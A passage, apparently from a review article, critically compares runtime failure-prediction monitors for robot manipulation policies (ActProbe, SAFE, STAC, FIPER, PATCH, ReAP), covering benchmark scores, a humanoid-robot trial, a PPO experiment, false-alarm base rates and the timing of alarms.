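| π0.5, RoboCasa, multi-stage | seen | 82.7 | 80.9 | 74.7 | – |

(STAC-Single scored 77.7 on the multi-stage tasks. It does not apply to OpenVLA.)

ActProbe scored between 70.0 and 82.7 on seen tasks and between 71.4 and 76.3 on unseen ones. SAFE did better in two settings, both with seen tasks. SAFE-MLP led on OpenVLA, and all four versions of SAFE in the comparison beat ActProbe on π0.5's single-stage tasks. Hidden states contain more information than actions, but Huang and colleagues argue that hidden states mix the policy's behaviour with the appearance of the scene. A classifier trained on them may learn what failure looks like in one kitchen and do poorly in another.

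Huang and colleagues report that ActProbe beats SAFE-MLP by 9.0 points on unseen tasks. But its lead over the best alternative in each setting averages 3.8 points, and is only 0.7 on π0.5. On GR00T, STAC-Single came within 2.5 points of ActProbe without training on failures.

Some of the AUC may also reflect run length. Failed runs in these benchmarks typically continue until the time limit, while successful ones end earlier. If the limit is 48 chunks, the first quarter of a failed run is 12 chunks, but the first quarter of a run that succeeds after 24 chunks is only 6. ActProbe's classifier can use the elapsed time, and its highest score so far never falls, so the extra chunks can raise a failed run's score for reasons unrelated to its actions. SAFE-MLP has the same problem because it adds up its scores. Comparing runs after a fixed number of chunks would remove this effect.

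Even at face value, an AUC of 73.8 means that about one in four pairs of failed and successful runs is ranked in the wrong order. The scores improve later in the run, when there is less time to intervene. In its own simulated tests, *SAFE* reports average AUCs over whole runs of 81.4 for SAFE-MLP on seen tasks and 78.0 on unseen ones.

### A humanoid robot and a PPO experiment

Huang and colleagues also took the classifier trained on GR00T's simulated runs and tested it on a real humanoid robot, the Unitree G1-D. GR00T controlled the robot as it tried to pick up a yellow pear or a milk carton and place it in a dish. They ran 12 trials of each task, then replayed the recorded actions through the monitors. A monitor was correct if it raised an alarm in a failed trial or raised no alarm in a successful one.

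ActProbe was correct in 6 of the 12 pear trials and 5 of the 12 carton trials, compared with 2 and 3 for SAFE-MLP and 0 and 1 for STAC-Single. But on neither task did it do better than the better of two monitors that ignore the robot, one that always raises an alarm and one that never does. The first is correct in every failed trial and the second in every successful one, so one of them must be correct in at least 6 of 12. ActProbe's thresholds came entirely from simulation, which may explain much of the poor results.

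The PPO experiment used ActProbe to save training time. GR00T was trained in simulation to pick up a bottle of salad dressing, with a reward only on success. When ActProbe predicted failure with high confidence, the software ended the attempt and started another. Training reached the standard method's final success rate with 2.9 times fewer simulation steps.

This figure also includes the benefit of restarting simulated robots as soon as they succeeded, whereas the standard method made them wait for the time limit. The other tests used a fixed classifier, but this one was retrained and its threshold reset after every PPO step to keep up with the changing policy. The experiment shows that the signals can be useful during reinforcement learning, but not that a classifier trained once would remain accurate as the policy changed.

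It is also unclear whether the signals would work for policies trained by reinforcement learning from the start. Many demonstrations contain smooth movements, so a policy that imitates them would tend to move smoothly when it is succeeding. But a pendulum policy may correctly switch from full torque in one direction (2) to full torque in the other (-2), which gives a TCE of 16. The optimal Lunar Lander policy runs its engine at full throttle or not at all. Large, abrupt actions would be normal for both policies, so a classifier would need successful runs of the same policy to learn that such actions don't indicate failure.

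### Adding what the robot sees

FIPER checks both the policy's actions and the camera images. Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025), in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, argue that a policy may cope with an unfamiliar scene. A policy can also be briefly uncertain during a successful run. FIPER therefore raises an alarm only when the scene stays unfamiliar and the policy stays uncertain.

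FIPER detects unfamiliar observations with two small networks, one with fixed random weights and one trained to reproduce the first's output on observations from successful runs. Their outputs differ on new kinds of observations. To measure uncertainty about the action, FIPER draws many chunks from the policy and estimates their entropy, which is low if the chunks cluster around a few plans and high if they are scattered. It sums each measure over a short window of recent steps.

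On three simulated and two real tasks, FIPER's best version caught 91% of failures, on average after 30% of the maximum run length, but it also raised an alarm in 35% of successful runs. When either sign alone was enough for an alarm, it caught every failure but raised an alarm in 95% of successful runs. The unfamiliarity measure separated failures from successes more clearly than the action measure, which is evidence against relying on actions alone.

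*PATCH* (Zhou, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the planned actions to choose which part of the image to monitor. It calculates the path the robot's hand will take under the current chunk and marks that corridor in the image from an overhead camera. A network predicts how the corridor should look as the robot moves. PATCH pauses the robot if something in the corridor persistently differs from the prediction and isn't part of the robot.

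The test used 400 short recordings of two robot arms, one folding a towel and the other putting a cup on a rack. The table shows how often each monitor raised an alarm. An alarm is correct only in the bottom row.

| Situation | FIPER-style monitor | PATCH |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing unusual | 3% | 5% |
| Clutter outside the corridor | 26% | 4% |
| Hand or towel briefly in the way | 39% | 7% |
| Obstacle that stays in the corridor | 86% | 97% |

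In 20 live trials with disturbances, the robot completed its task 17 times with PATCH and 6 times with the FIPER-style monitor. The FIPER-style monitor detected 16 of the disturbances but often failed to detect that the path was clear again. PATCH needs fixed, calibrated cameras, and it detects obstacles, not bad plans, so it would not stop a robot from reaching for the wrong cup along a clear path.

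### How many alarms are real?

The share of alarms that are real depends heavily on how often the robot fails. Suppose that 5% of runs fail, and that the monitor catches 80% of failures and raises an alarm in 15% of successes. Out of 1,000 runs:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed runs | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Successful runs | 142.5 | 807.5 | 950 |
| All runs | 182.5 | 817.5 | 1,000 |

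Only 40 of the 182.5 alarms, or about 22%, are real. If half of all runs failed, 84% of the same monitor's alarms would be real. Benchmark failure rates are often closer to half, so an operator who relied on benchmark results would expect far more of the alarms to be real. The monitor is still informative at a failure rate of 5%, because a run without an alarm has only a 1.2% chance of failing.

Whether a monitor with so many false alarms is worth using depends on what an alarm costs. Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026), in *RESCUE*, derive the highest false-alarm rate at which stopping and restarting the robot still pays off. In simplified form it is

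f = [p / (1 - p)] × d × (saving per caught failure) / (cost per false alarm),

where p is the share of runs that fail and d is the share of failures the monitor catches. In the example, p / (1 - p) is 1/19. If catching a failure saves as much as a false alarm costs, the limit is about 4.2%. A monitor with a false-alarm rate of 15% pays off only if each caught failure saves at least 3.6 times the cost of a false alarm. That is plausible if a failure would injure somebody, but not if it means only that a cup stays on the table.

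### Confident wrong plans and changed conditions

Disagreement between chunks reveals a policy that keeps changing its plan. If a robot reaches steadily for the wrong cup, each new chunk matches the last and the TCE stays near zero. Jiang and colleagues found that π0.5 usually went for the old target after they changed the instruction, which suggests that such errors can be common. ActProbe might still detect movements of unusual size or a run that takes too long, but the robot may grasp the wrong cup before either occurs.

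Agia and colleagues treat this as a separate kind of failure that STAC can't detect. They add a vision-language model that checks the video for signs that the robot is making progress. The combination caught over 97% of failures in their tests, 18% more than either part alone. The vision-language model took 14 seconds on average to answer, which they consider acceptable because a robot that isn't making progress rarely needs an immediate response. That would be too slow for a robot that is confidently about to knock something over. Faster alternatives may be possible, since *Progress Probes P²* reports that simple probes of π0.5's internal activations match or beat monitors based on vision-language models.

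Changed conditions can invalidate the false-alarm guarantee. Römer and colleagues calibrated FIPER for false-alarm rates between 1% and 10%, but the version with a formal guarantee raised an alarm in 16% of successful runs. Their test runs included altered objects and starting positions, which the guarantee does not cover. The version that caught 91% of failures uses a threshold without a formal guarantee.

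### Does the warning come in time?

ActProbe's tests measure how much of a run has passed when the alarm sounds, but not whether the alarm came before or after the mistake. *ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) made that comparison for several other monitors by having a vision-language model estimate when each failed run started to go wrong. The table shows the results for π0 on ten long LIBERO tasks, with 60 failed runs. The false-alarm rates follow from other figures in the paper.

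| Monitor | Failures caught | Successes with an alarm | Average alarm time, as a share of the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| STAC | 94% | 78% | 7.6% before the mistake |
| FIPER | 85% | 12% | 17.7% after |
| SAFE-MLP | 84% | 11% | 1.9% after |
| ReAP | 78% | 5% | 4.5% before |

STAC's alarms came early mainly because it raised so many. FIPER was much more selective, but its alarm came well after the mistake on average. ReAP, Liu and colleagues' own monitor, raised few false alarms and on average warned before the mistake, but it missed more failures than the others.

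ReAP was early partly because it examines a planned chunk before the robot executes it. One network learns from images of successful and failed runs to judge how risky a scene looks. A second network uses the current image and the planned chunk to predict how the first would represent the scene a few steps later. In a test on OpenVLA, replacing the planned actions with actions from another run of the same task made the predictions clearly worse, so ReAP does use the plan. However, its balanced accuracy fell to 68% on tasks missing from its training data. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes not flagged, and guessing would give 50%.

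An early warning is useful only if the robot can respond in a way that might prevent the failure. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues took 66 failed simulated runs of OpenVLA-OFT, returned the simulator to many saved points in each run, and tried different responses from there. Only 14 runs had a point from which letting the policy continue would have succeeded at least half the time. The number rose to 34 if the robot could also use a fixed recovery movement, in which it paused, released any object it was holding and backed away. In the other 32 runs, neither response met this standard at any saved point, so even a much earlier alarm would not have helped without a better response.

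Stopping the robot and starting again is always possible in a simulator, but it takes time. For the tested policies, which failed fairly rarely, even a detector that caught every failure immediately could have a false-alarm rate of only 2.0% to 3.3% before it did worse than never intervening. None of the real monitors in the main comparison did better than never intervening. The calculation counts only time and restarts, since a failed run in the simulator does no damage. If a failure could break the robot or hurt someone, an operator could accept many more false alarms.
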